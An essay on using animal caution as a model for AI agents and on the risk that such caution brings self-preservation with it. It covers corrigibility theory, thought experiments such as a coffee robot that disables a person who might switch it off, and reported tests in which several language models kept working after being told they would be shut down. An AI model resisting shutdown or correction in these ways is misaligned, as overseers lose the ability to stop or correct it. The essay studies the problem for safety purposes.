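# Animal Caution as a Model for AI Agents: The Problem of Self-Preservation

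## Caution in animals and control of AI agents: the background

Most animals are cautious around unfamiliar things. They slow down, look for longer, test the thing if they can, and keep an escape route open. Biologists call this aversion to novelty neophobia, and it is useful when a single bad meal or kick can be fatal. People who build AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions over many steps, would like them to hesitate before doing irreversible harm. Animal caution is a natural model for this, but it seems to serve the animal's own survival, whereas people need to be able to stop or change an AI agent. If the agent acquires a motive to survive along with the caution, it may resist the people responsible for it.

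Common ravens approach new food cautiously. *Why Do Ravens Fear Their Food?* (Heinrich, 1988) reports a winter study of how ravens approached 135 meat piles and carcasses in western Maine, based on 1,520 hours of observation. A raven typically landed on the snow 5 to 10 metres from a new bait and walked slowly towards it, stopping often to examine it. Within about 5 metres it began to leap violently straight up, taking a few steps between leaps. It then pecked the bait and flew off, sometimes for several hours, before returning to repeat the sequence. The leaping stopped once the raven had started to feed. Ravens first pecked the carcasses of local animals, such as deer and hares, within 7 hours of discovering them. They left cattle and sheep, which they had probably never encountered, untouched for 25 to 74 hours.

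Heinrich wondered whether the birds had learned this from people who shot and trapped them, so he reared two groups of nestlings by hand. In all 69 staged encounters with animals and objects new to the bird, it made the same leaps. The behaviour is therefore innate, but its purpose is less certain. Heinrich suggests that an apparent carcass may be a sleeping or sick animal that can still lash out, and that the leaps provoke it into moving while the raven is still out of reach.

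In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) tested 1,439 birds of 136 species with one procedure. Each bird got familiar food on its own and, in a separate trial, the same food next to an object it had never seen. The experimenters scaled the objects to the size of the bird and followed common rules for their colour and texture. They measured how much longer the bird took to touch its food when the object was there. Overall, the object slowed the birds down. Species with narrow diets hesitated more than species that eat many kinds of food. Migratory species hesitated more than resident ones, by an estimated 136 seconds, though the credible interval runs from 6 to 275 seconds. Individual birds that held back in one round also tended to hold back in the next, about two weeks later.

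The pattern makes sense if birds are more cautious when they face more danger, since migrants keep passing through places whose hazards they have had no time to learn. But about 90% of the birds lived in laboratories and zoos, and the experiment tested only their responses to strange objects, not to strange foods or predators. The effect of a strange object can be large within a single species. *Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition* reports that 15 house sparrows took 94 seconds on average to feed from an ordinary dish and 1,031 seconds when something new sat beside it. A keychain delayed them for more than half an hour, and an egg for only three and a half minutes.

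### Danger signal, stake and response

Caution, as the word is used here, means slowing, checking, asking or holding back when an action might cause a serious loss. Any system that does this, living or built, has three parts:

- The **danger signal** is the part that estimates how likely harm is.
- The **stake** is the loss that the danger signal is multiplied by: whose harm counts, and how much.
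- The **response** is what the system then does, such as stopping, testing or retreating.

If *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the disadvantage of being careful (a delayed meal, say), then caution is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The formula does not specify who suffers the loss. If the loss is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, a chance of harm above one in a thousand is enough to justify waiting.

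The strangeness of a carcass, along with features such as its size, signals danger to a raven. The raven responds with a halting walk, leaps, a peck and flight. On the face of it, the raven's own body is at stake.

A smoke alarm shows that a system can be cautious when its stake is entirely outside itself. The danger signal is particles in the air, the response is the horn, and the stake is the lives of the people asleep upstairs. The alarm contains no record of those lives. Its manufacturer weighed them against the nuisance of false alarms when choosing the trigger level. Nothing in the design counts the alarm's own destruction in a fire as a loss, and the alarm doesn't resist when somebody takes out the battery. This is encouraging, but a smoke alarm makes no plans and couldn't protect its battery whatever its stake was, so it doesn't resolve the hard case of a machine that could.

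An animal's estimate of danger can also change while what it has to lose stays the same. A wild rat that finds new food stretches its neck towards it, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away; if no illness follows, it eats more next time. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, observed a milder form of this caution on a farm outside Warsaw, in a colony of about 50 rats that nobody had poisoned or trapped for four years. They put familiar pellets in one compartment of a box and the same pellets coated with a new spice in the other, for five days per spice. On the first day the rats were slow to take the spiced pellets and often came up, sniffed and left without one. By the third day the delay was back to normal. The rats had just as much to lose on the third day as on the first, so presumably their estimate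 of the danger had fallen.

The danger signal is also distinct from novelty. Heinrich, Marzluff and Adams (1995), in *Fear and Food Recognition in Naive Common Ravens*, gave hand-reared ravens a long series of things they had never seen. The birds touched balls and other round objects within 2.5 seconds on average, but large dead mammals only after nearly 16 hours. They tore a ball of aluminium foil to shreds almost at once, yet ignored a long roll of the same foil for nearly a day, though both shapes were equally new. Heinrich had earlier thought that ravens feared new things in general, but he and his colleagues withdrew that claim after these results. Ravens seem to start life with rough expectations about which new things to fear, and experience then adjusts them. The first dead raccoon kept the birds away for a day, but they touched later ones in under two hours.

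### Agents that learn by predicting

An agent, in AI research, is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, which in turn affect what it observes next. Think of a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. One common way to train such a robot is reinforcement learning. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring in more reward over time. The quantity it learns to maximize is usually a sum of the form

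*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (a number between 0 and 1) makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The designer decides what earns reward. In the hospital it might be +1 for each delivery.

A terminal state is one after which the agent stops acting and collects no more reward. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks receives no penalty unless the designer has added one for falling. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that death gives a learning agent no direct feedback. The agent therefore needs another way to learn to avoid death, and they try an artificial form of fear. Animals have the same difficulty because they can't learn from their own deaths, so they have to be cautious before the harm occurs.

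Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, given what the agent observes and does. The difference between the prediction and what then happens is the prediction error. If the robot's model predicts that a certain push of the motors will move the robot forward 50 centimetres, and the robot moves only 20, the prediction error is 30 centimetres. Training uses such errors to make the model's predictions more accurate.

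Designers of agents that learn from prediction error look to animal caution mainly because these agents already have a danger signal. An agent computes its prediction error in order to learn, and a large error is a sign that its training did not cover the current situation well. Its forecasts of what its own actions will do are least reliable in such situations, so slowing down is sensible. The signal also requires no list of dangers written in advance, which matters because nobody can write down everything that might go wrong in a hospital corridor.

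But prediction error is a crude signal of danger, as novelty is for the ravens. It is high for harmless static on a broken screen and low for a familiar staircase that could destroy the robot. The error also arrives only after the prediction has failed, which may be too late, so a careful agent needs to estimate its uncertainty beforehand or have a low-risk way of testing, as the raven does with its leaps.

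A surprise signal alone does not make an agent hold back. Sanchez and colleagues note that one of the two main lines of research on internally generated rewards uses them to make agents explore novel states. Such curiosity is more or less the opposite of caution, yet it can use the same measurement. Surprise leads to caution only when the agent also has something at stake and a way to respond.

Something is holding the wheel of the robot that moved 20 centimetres when it had predicted 50. It may be a cable that will damage the motor, or it may be a patient's foot. The prediction error is 30 centimetres in both cases, and the robot should stop in both. It would do so whether it was designed to protect its motor or to protect the patient. The two designs would behave differently when protecting the patient means damaging the motor, or when a nurse reaches for the off switch.

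### Shutdown, correction and corrigibility

Shutdown means stopping an agent from running, temporarily or permanently. Correction means changing an agent's goals, memory or behaviour, for instance by retraining it. Unlike a stopped agent, a corrected agent keeps running, possibly with different goals.

The standard name for an agent's willingness to accept both is corrigibility. The term comes to AI safety from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. The philosopher David Thorstad restates their four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent

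- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, when these break;
- keeps the programmers able to correct it or shut it down as the system develops.

Corrigibility requires an agent to care about people's control over it, not just to be indifferent to being shut down. A hospital robot with no preference about being on or off would let the nurse press the off button. But it would also roll past a button with a loose wire, because it would place no value on the button working. It would repair the wire only if it gave some weight to people's control over it.

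Researchers disagree about whether such an agent may switch itself off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) requires that the agent not seek to press its own shutdown button or cause someone else to press it. Thorstad drops that condition from his version of the problem, since he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The disagreement matters more for cautious agents because they might choose to stop altogether, and a robot that shuts down at every surprise is useless. Shutting down can also be dangerous in the middle of a task, such as lifting a patient.

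Nobody has a general method for making agents corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, more than a decade after the paper by Soares and colleagues. There are partial results; for example, some learning algorithms let people interrupt the agent repeatedly without distorting what it learns, but this guarantee holds only in the long run.

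Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting agents to resist shutdown, at least where the result would be a catastrophe for humanity, relies on substantial unstated assumptions about what the agents value. An agent may have several goals, and respect for what people want may be one of them. Even if staying on would help with one goal, it may not be best for the agent's goals taken together. He also warns that some proposed remedies make agents markedly worse at their work. His objection makes the agent's stakes central, and a design borrowed from animals would change those stakes.

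### The argument in four premises

The worry about copying animal caution, and the hope of avoiding the problem, rest on four claims that need to be tested separately, because a person can accept some and reject others. A biologist might object that animals protect more than themselves, and an engineer might reply that designers can choose which parts to copy. Some researchers deny the last claim, arguing that a machine must have something of its own to lose before it can care about anyone else. If all four claims are true, designers should copy the animal's danger signal and response but replace the animal's own stake with a different one.

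1. Animal caution has the animal's own future as its stake.
2. A copy of that caution in an AI agent may carry the same stake over, so that the agent's own future becomes what it protects.
3. An agent with that stake counts shutdown as a loss, and so has a reason to avoid it.
4. An agent can be cautious on behalf of others without having that stake.

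## What an animal's caution protects

Ecologists have a formula for how much food an animal should give up to stay safe, and they have measured how much animals do give up. The formula makes precise the claim that an animal's caution protects its own future, because it includes a term for what the animal would lose by dying. That term counts offspring, not years of life, so it usually reflects the animal's own future but doesn't have to.

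An animal has to eat, and it is usually in more danger while feeding than while hiding. Nonacs and Blumstein (2010) list several ways animals defend themselves. Animals grow spines or shells, use energy on fleeing and alarm calls, or eat less because they are watching for predators or keeping to safer places with less food. All of these leave less energy for reproduction.

Watching for predators shows why an animal shouldn't be as careful as possible. *The Ecology of Fear* (Brown, Laundre and Gurung, 1999) models an animal's risk of death as *m*/(*k* + *bu*), where *m* is how often it meets predators, *u* is the share of its time it spends looking around, *b* is how much looking helps, and a smaller *k* means a deadlier predator. With *m* = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *b* = 4, one of the paper's examples, an animal that never looks up has a risk of 0.1. Looking up half the time cuts this to about 0.033,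 but looking up all the time only cuts it to 0.02, and the animal then eats nothing. An animal also has to settle on a level of wariness before there is any sign of a predator, and it will miss meals if the level is too high and probably die if it is too low.

### The cost of predation

The ecologist Joel Brown found a way to express danger in units of food. In *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* (1988), he argued that an animal feeding optimally should leave a patch of food when its rate of harvest only just makes up for the energy it burns while feeding, the other opportunities it misses, and the danger from predators. Energy burned is already in the right units, but he needed a way to convert the risk of death into an amount of food.

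*Ecology of fear* (Brown, Kotler and Bouskila, 2001) uses this exchange rate in a model of gerbils and the barn owls that hunt them in the Negev Desert. A gerbil can search for seeds or stay in its burrow, and only searching exposes it to owls. Its fitness (roughly, its expected number of descendants) is its probability of surviving the period multiplied by *F*, its expected fitness if it survives. *F* increases with *e*, the energy the gerbil has gained.

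Suppose the gerbil could search for one more minute. If μ is its risk of death per minute, the danger takes away μ × *F* of expected fitness. Each unit of energy it finds adds d*F*/d*e*, which is the fitness gained per unit of energy. The extra minute is worthwhile only if the food adds at least as much fitness as the danger removes, so the energy needed to make up for the danger is

*P* = μ*F* / (d*F*/d*e*)

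*P* is the cost of predation, in units of energy per minute. If μ is 0.001 a minute, *F* is 10 and d*F*/d*e* is 0.02, the gerbil loses 0.01 of expected fitness in each minute outside. A unit of energy adds 0.02 to its fitness, so *P* is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or half a unit of energy a minute. If *F* were 20 and the other numbers stayed the same, *P* would double to one unit a minute, even though the owls would be no more dangerous.

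The gerbil also burns energy, say 0.3 units a minute while searching and 0.1 while resting, so searching uses an extra 0.2. It should go back to its burrow when it finds less than 0.7 units a minute (0.2 for the extra effort and 0.5 for the danger). The title of a later review, *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* (2004), compares the extra food an animal needs to make up for danger to the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs.

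An animal's danger signal has to estimate μ, and *F* is the stake. The term d*F*/d*e* converts the loss into food. It is large for a starving animal, which may need the next meal to survive the night. Dividing by it makes *P* small, so hungry animals should take more risks. The formula has no separate penalty for death. Death counts as a loss only because it ends the animal's chances of leaving more descendants, much as a terminal state ends a learning agent's chances of future reward.

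### Measuring the cost in the field

Experimenters measure the drawbacks of feeding in a place by how much food animals leave behind. They mix a known weight of seeds into a tray of sand and leave it for animals to find. The seeds get harder to find as the animal eats them, so its harvest slows until staying is no longer worthwhile. Ecologists call the amount left in the tray the giving-up density. An animal that leaves a lot of food must have needed a high rate of harvest to stay, so the drawbacks of feeding there must have been large.

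van der Merwe and Brown (2008), in *Mapping the Landscape of Fear of the Cape Ground Squirrel (Xerus inauris)*, laid out a grid of such food patches across the ground of three squirrel colonies in a South African national park. They converted the leftovers into the harvest rate at which the squirrels had quit, in joules per minute, and drew a map with contour lines of equal cost. Only 3 to 22% of the area, depending on the colony, cost the squirrels less than 2,500 joules a minute. Between 31 and 92% cost them more than 5,000. The cost seemed to depend mainly on how close the squirrels were to a burrow and how clearly they could see around them. These figures include the energy that the squirrels burned, so it is the difference between one place and another that reflects danger.

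Animals may be wrong about where the danger is. Ceradini and Chalfoun (2017), in *When perception reflects reality*, checked this in a Wyoming grassland where cheatgrass, an invasive plant, grows thickly in some places. At each of eight sites they set out seven pairs of trays for six nights, with 5 grams of sunflower seeds in a litre of sand in each tray. One tray of each pair stood under a shrub and the other 1.5 metres away in the open. Where cheatgrass was dense, rodents took more seed from the trays under shrubs than from those in the open, perhaps because thick grass slows a mouse running for cover. Where cheatgrass was sparse, there was no clear difference between the trays.

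Ceradini and Chalfoun also trapped, tagged and released deer mice to estimate how many survived from month to month. On ground without shrubs, the odds of survival fell by 37% for every additional 10% of cheatgrass cover (confidence interval 6–58%). Where shrubs covered more than 18% of the ground, cheatgrass had no clear effect. Broadly, then, deer mice were most likely to disappear where rodents fed most warily. This is good evidence that the rodents' caution reflects real danger, although the researchers couldn't tell whether a missing mouse had died or moved away.

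But the paired-tray experiment mainly tests how a mouse responds to signs of danger, because only the danger differs between the trays. The mouse has the same future to lose at both, and about the same need for food. To test the rest of the formula, researchers have to change the animal's condition and keep the danger the same.

*Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* reports an experiment of this kind in a large outdoor aviary. Some gerbils got dishes of extra seeds, and barn owls were present on some nights. The gerbils left more food in the trays when owls were present, as expected. They also left more when they had extra seeds, and those given extra food responded more strongly to owls the following night. A well-fed gerbil has a better future to lose and less need of the next seed, and both raise *P*. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but it shows that animals facing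 the same predators become more careful when they are better off.

### The asset-protection principle

Colin Clark, a mathematician who worked on animal behaviour, turned this into a general rule in 1994. He called it the asset-protection principle: the more future reproduction an animal has to lose, the more careful it should be. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, draws two predictions from Clark's model. Animals should become less willing to risk meeting predators as they build up assets such as body size, but they should generally become more willing as the feeding season goes on.

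Both predictions follow from the cost of predation, although they seem to contradict each other. Imagine a young salmon whose fitness at the end of the season will equal its size, so each unit of growth is worth one unit of fitness. It has a size of 100 and can expect to grow by 10 a day. With 30 days left, *F* is about 100 + 300 = 400 (ignoring the chance that it dies in the meantime). If the risk of death while feeding is 0.001 an hour, the salmon must gain 0.4 units of growth an hour to make up for the danger. A salmon of the same size with only five days left has an *F* of 150 and needs to gain only 0.15, so it should take more risks because it has less future growth to lose.

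A salmon that has grown on schedule will be at 350 with five days left. Its *F* is still 400, so it should be exactly as careful as it was at the start. An animal stands to lose both its existing assets and its future gains, and one can replace the other.

The principle has a limit, because caution depends on the ratio of *F* to d*F*/d*e*, not on *F* alone. If an animal's future and each meal doubled in value, its caution would not change. Better-off animals are more careful only if *F* grows faster, in proportion, than the value of the next meal. Brown, Kotler and Bouskila use the example fitness function (1 + *be*)^α, where *b* and α are constants. The ratio is then (1 + *be*)/(α*b*), which rises with energy. If fitness grew exponentially with energy, the ratio would stay constant, and better-off animals would be no more careful.

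Suppose a designer copies this kind of caution into a hospital robot that values only the number of deliveries it makes. If the robot expects to make 10 more deliveries, a 1% chance of being stopped for good reduces that expected total by 0.1 of a delivery. If it expects to make 1,000 more, the same chance reduces the total by 10, so the robot would gain by skipping up to nine deliveries to remove the risk. An agent that expects to achieve more would lose more by stopping, which is worrying because the agents with the most to lose would also tend to be the most capable.

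A fall down the stairs and a nurse pressing the off switch count the same in this calculation, because either one ends the deliveries. A gerbil, unlike the robot, loses nothing by treating everything that could kill it as an enemy, because an owl is never trying to correct the gerbil's behaviour. The salmon with five days left suggests a way to reduce the robot's problem. A robot that cares only about the deliveries on tonight's list has very little to lose by the time it reaches the last one.

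### Animals that give up their lives

Natural selection favours genes that spread, so it favours an animal's survival only as far as survival helps spread the animal's genes. Survival usually helps a great deal, because a dead animal can't breed. But for some animals, dying is part of the best available way to reproduce, and these animals do not always put their own survival first.

Sockeye salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and they die soon after they spawn. Before spawning, a salmon has all of its reproduction ahead of it, so it benefits from avoiding bears. Afterwards *F* is zero, and being eaten no longer reduces its reproductive success. Males of the antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, put so much into a breeding season of a few weeks that their stress hormones rise, their immune systems fail and they all die before they are a year old. The male redback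 spider somersaults onto the female's fangs during mating, and a male that she eats tends to fertilise more of her eggs than one that gets away.

These animals all give up their lives for their own offspring, but a worker honeybee usually has none. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting catches in its skin and tears out of her body as she pulls away, which kills her. Her genes get into the next generation mainly through her mother, the queen, so defending the nest can do more to pass them on than living longer would. The queen, who lays eggs, has a smoother sting and can sting rival queens without dying.

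Biologists express this with Hamilton's rule. Selection can favour a sacrifice when *r* × *B* is greater than *C*. Here *r* is how closely the animal is related to those it helps, *B* is the number of extra offspring they have as a result, and *C* is the number of offspring the animal gives up. For full siblings, *r* is usually one half. Selection could then favour an animal that would have had two offspring but dies to save full siblings who will have five between them, because half of five is more than two.

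A honeybee may give up her life defending the nest, but away from it she rarely stings unless trapped and usually flies off. The colony also divides its work by something like the asset-protection principle. Young workers stay in the nest and look after the brood, while older ones, which have less working life left to lose, go out to forage.

An animal's caution usually protects its own future, but it can also protect others. Parents defend their young, and a honeybee may die defending its colony. These cases show that a danger signal and a response can work to protect something other than the animal itself, even though nobody designed them. They don't show that evolution produces concern for others in general, since the bee dies for close relatives.

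### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

The claim that an animal's caution protects its future can be about evolutionary function, meaning that cautious animals left more descendants, which is why caution is common today. It can also be about motive, meaning that the animal holds back because it wants to go on living. Caution can serve this function even in an animal that has no such motive. Similarly, people enjoy sugar because it supplied their ancestors with energy, but a child who wants a biscuit isn't thinking about energy.

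The formula for the cost of predation describes what an animal's caution does for it. A gerbil doesn't know the value of μ or *F*, but its hunger, fat reserves, fear of open ground and reaction to owls together make it behave roughly as if it had done the calculation. The deer mice in Wyoming would need only a tendency to eat near shrubs and avoid thick grass. Mice with too much or too little of this tendency would have left fewer descendants, so the mice alive now can be sensibly cautious without any idea of death. The innate leaps of Heinrich's ravens don't require any thought of the future either.

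The seed-tray experiments can't show whether animals also have a survival drive, meaning a motive to stay alive for its own sake. A general wish to survive and a set of particular fears and appetites would produce much the same behaviour where the species evolved, though the behaviour might differ somewhere new. Dodos evolved without natural predators and showed no fear of the people who killed them. This fits the idea that animals fear particular things rather than death, but it doesn't prove it, because a dodo that badly wanted to live would also have stood still if it didn't recognise the danger. Humans, at least, clearly do have the general motive, since a person who feels perfectly well can be terrified by a diagnosis.

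The difference matters when a designer copies an animal's caution. The designer might copy only the working parts, for instance by making a robot slow down and test its path whenever its prediction error is high. That robot would have no *F*. It would be careful when the signal was triggered, but it would not resist being switched off unless that also triggered the signal.

Another designer might instead copy the function of caution, by making the robot value its future and leaving it to decide when to be careful. This robot wouldn't need a survival instinct, which some people expect machines to lack because they did not evolve. It could work out that losing its future is bad and apply that conclusion to every threat it could recognise, including ones no animal has faced. In that respect it would protect itself more consistently than a gerbil, whose fears cover only the dangers that killed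 its ancestors and those it has since learned about.

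## Three ways a machine can come to protect itself

Suppose a hospital robot rolls away whenever a nurse reaches for its off switch. The robot may value its own continuation, or it may only be trying to finish its deliveries. If a language model controls it, it may be acting the way robots act in stories. The behavior would look the same in each case, but each cause needs a different repair, so the designers have to find out why the robot rolls away before they can fix it.

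A survival drive is a motive to keep existing for its own sake. A robot could have one because its designers reward it for every minute it stays on, or because many rounds of selection have favoured robots that last. The remedy is to remove that reward and retrain the robot. Finishing its deliveries wouldn't help, so designers can recognise the drive when the robot avoids the off switch even though it has no deliveries left and an equally good replacement is waiting.

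Instrumental self-preservation means protecting oneself only because continuing helps to achieve some other goal. A robot needs only an unfinished goal and the knowledge that it can't pursue that goal while switched off. The motive goes away when no tasks remain, when another robot will do the work just as well, or when the robot gives enough weight to people's control over it. Its sign is resistance to being stopped that rises and falls with the harm stopping would do to the task.

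One formula covers both motives. Let *D* be the number of deliveries that patients would miss if the robot stopped, *V* the value that the robot places on its own continuation, measured in deliveries, and *E* the number of deliveries it would have to skip in order to escape. The robot resists when

*D* + *V* > *E*

If escaping takes as long as one delivery, *E* is 1. A robot with ten deliveries left, no replacement and no survival drive will run, because 10 is more than 1. If a replacement will make all ten deliveries, *D* is zero and the same robot stays put. A robot whose *V* is 3 runs in both cases. Designers can test for a survival drive by making *D* zero, but they also have to make escape quick, because a robot whose *V* is only 0.5 would stay put when *E* is 1 and pass the test despite having the drive.

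Imitated self-preservation is self-protective behaviour learned by reproducing how people and fictional characters act in text. Many AI agents now run on language models, which learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. That text includes people pleading for their lives and fictional computers, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that turn on the crew. A model given a scene in which a company plans to scrap its AI system can imitate these many examples. Different training text, or further training on different conduct, should remove the behaviour. To detect imitation, designers can change details that matter to the story but not to the task, such as the character the model is playing, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

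Imitation can do harm, because a threat that a model copied from a novel is still a threat to the person who receives it. Imitation is also harder to predict, because the model need not weigh *D* against *E*.

### When a means becomes an end

Instrumental self-preservation can turn into a survival drive by accident. This is a case of mistaking a means for an end, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an AI assistant that can't tell the difference will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

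They then show how much damage a small mistake of this kind can do. In their example, an agent moves between three states. In the ordinary state it earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only, say, one time in 100. It then reaches the means, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, where it receives a large reward, say 100, before returning to the ordinary state. The best plan is to keep moving. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or roughly 0.97 per step.

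Now suppose the agent's reward function wrongly assigns 5 per step to the means, a twentieth of the end's value. Under that function, staying at the means yields 5 per step and a circuit only about 1.03, so the agent stays at the means forever. Its true reward is then -1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and his co-authors prove that, in this example, even a slight confusion of means and ends has the same effect if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

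A common way of training AI systems can cause this confusion. Developers show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. People consider what is likely to happen after a clip as well as what happens in it, but the usual method assumes they judge only the clip itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose partly by what they expect to follow, and each pair compares single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward for a state can equal its long-run value plus a constant. States that only lead to something good are then rewarded as if they were good in themselves.

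Being in operation could easily be one of those states for a robot. Someone judging clips of the hospital robot would presumably prefer to see it end up charged and upright rather than broken at the foot of the stairs, because a working robot will go on to deliver medicines. A reward function fitted to these choices might reward being charged and upright. Staying that way is much easier than continually making deliveries, so the robot could learn to sit on its charger and keep people away from the switch. It would then have a survival drive that nobody intended, even when *D* was zero.

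### Machines did not evolve

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people have little reason to expect machines to have a survival instinct. Natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and it built those goals into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems didn't evolve this way. In their view, intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal but doesn't supply one, so a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

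They argued mainly against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate people. They think this fear comes from looking at one violent primate. Orangutans are also among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance.

This is plausible as a claim about survival drives. Gerbils fear open ground because those that didn't left fewer descendants, and delivery robots have not gone through any comparable selection. But if Zador and LeCun are right, their argument is also a good reason not to copy animal caution wholesale. Machines would be easier to switch off than animals are to kill because machines lack a survival instinct. A designer who rewards a robot for staying alive, hoping to make it as careful as a gerbil, gives it that instinct.

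Selection does act on machines in a looser sense. Developers keep the versions that test well and drop the others, and customers choose between products. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this competition will favour selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this selection is closer to domestication, because people decide which systems to copy and can choose docile ones. They accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

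Breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the traits they want. A farmer who breeds from the calmest cows gets calm cows. A hospital that always reorders the robot model with the longest unbroken service record might, after enough rounds, get robots that are good at avoiding being switched off.

### Almost any goal

None of this rules out instrumental self-preservation, as other researchers told LeCun when he posted the article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript by Pace, records their exchange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, with some small probability *p*, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person first. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 – *p* if it leaves the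 button alone, and for certain if it presses it. Pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward, so the best plan includes pressing it, however small *p* is, even if the robot has no fear or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in surviving disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He also thought it would be stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to have a way to add new safeguards after unforeseen bad behaviour.

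The point about finished tasks is correct, and it also applies to a robot with only tonight's list to complete. But it doesn't help while the robot is still on its way, which is when a nurse is most likely to need the switch. Safeguards work only against dangers somebody has thought of. If harming a person counts as badly for the robot as losing 1,000 cups of coffee, it won't press Russell's button, but it might lock the kitchen door. Adding a safeguard later means changing the robot's goals, and a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to prevent that too if the new goals would lead to less coffee.

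Russell's robot illustrates the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. Some means, such as staying in operation, help with so many different goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Thorstad sets out the argument for shutdown resistance in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent improves its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
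2. So agents with those goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

His objection that an agent may have several goals applies to the move from the first step to the second. Suppose that each delivery is worth 1 to the hospital robot and that doing what the nurse asks is worth 50. With ten deliveries left, running away would gain it 10 and lose it 50, so it stops. Predicting resistance therefore requires specifying which goals the agent has, how much each one matters to it and how it settles conflicts between them.

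Thorstad adds that warnings about human extinction require an even stronger premise. They concern situations in which the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. An agent that gave any real weight to human welfare would have much more to lose by continuing in those situations.

This is a good reply to the claim that having goals is enough to produce resistance, but it doesn't show that real agents will have the right goals. The robot that values the nurse's request at 50 stops when it has ten deliveries ahead of it but runs when it has 1,000. Enough future deliveries can outweigh any fixed value placed on the request, so that value has to grow with the stakes, or the agent has to rule out resistance altogether. Much of the dispute is therefore about what machines value by default, before anyone has taken special care. Theorems about idealised agents can't settle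 that, because they have to assume the agent's preferences. Tests on language models offer some evidence, though they have their own problems.

### Resistance that depends on the task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. By his account, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to fetch each new problem with a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

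Instructions made a large difference. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instructions made clear that it should comply even if that interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a close copy of this test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight away. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition.

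| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message arrives without warning | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to comply if such a message arrives | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| Same priority, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown message arrives only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 episodes each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the earlier instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

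These results point to instrumental self-preservation. Finishing the maths first brings *D* to zero, and the resistance disappears, as we would expect if the model was protecting the task. A strong survival drive would have caused resistance there or when the model was threatened with replacement, but a weak one might not have, because the models were told to shut down in every condition and may give instructions more weight than their own continuation. Even zero failures in 1,000 episodes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The Google DeepMind researchers say that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, and that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

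It is also unclear whether the models treated the threat as real. Gemini's reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the episodes where it failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures that came after an instruction to comply.

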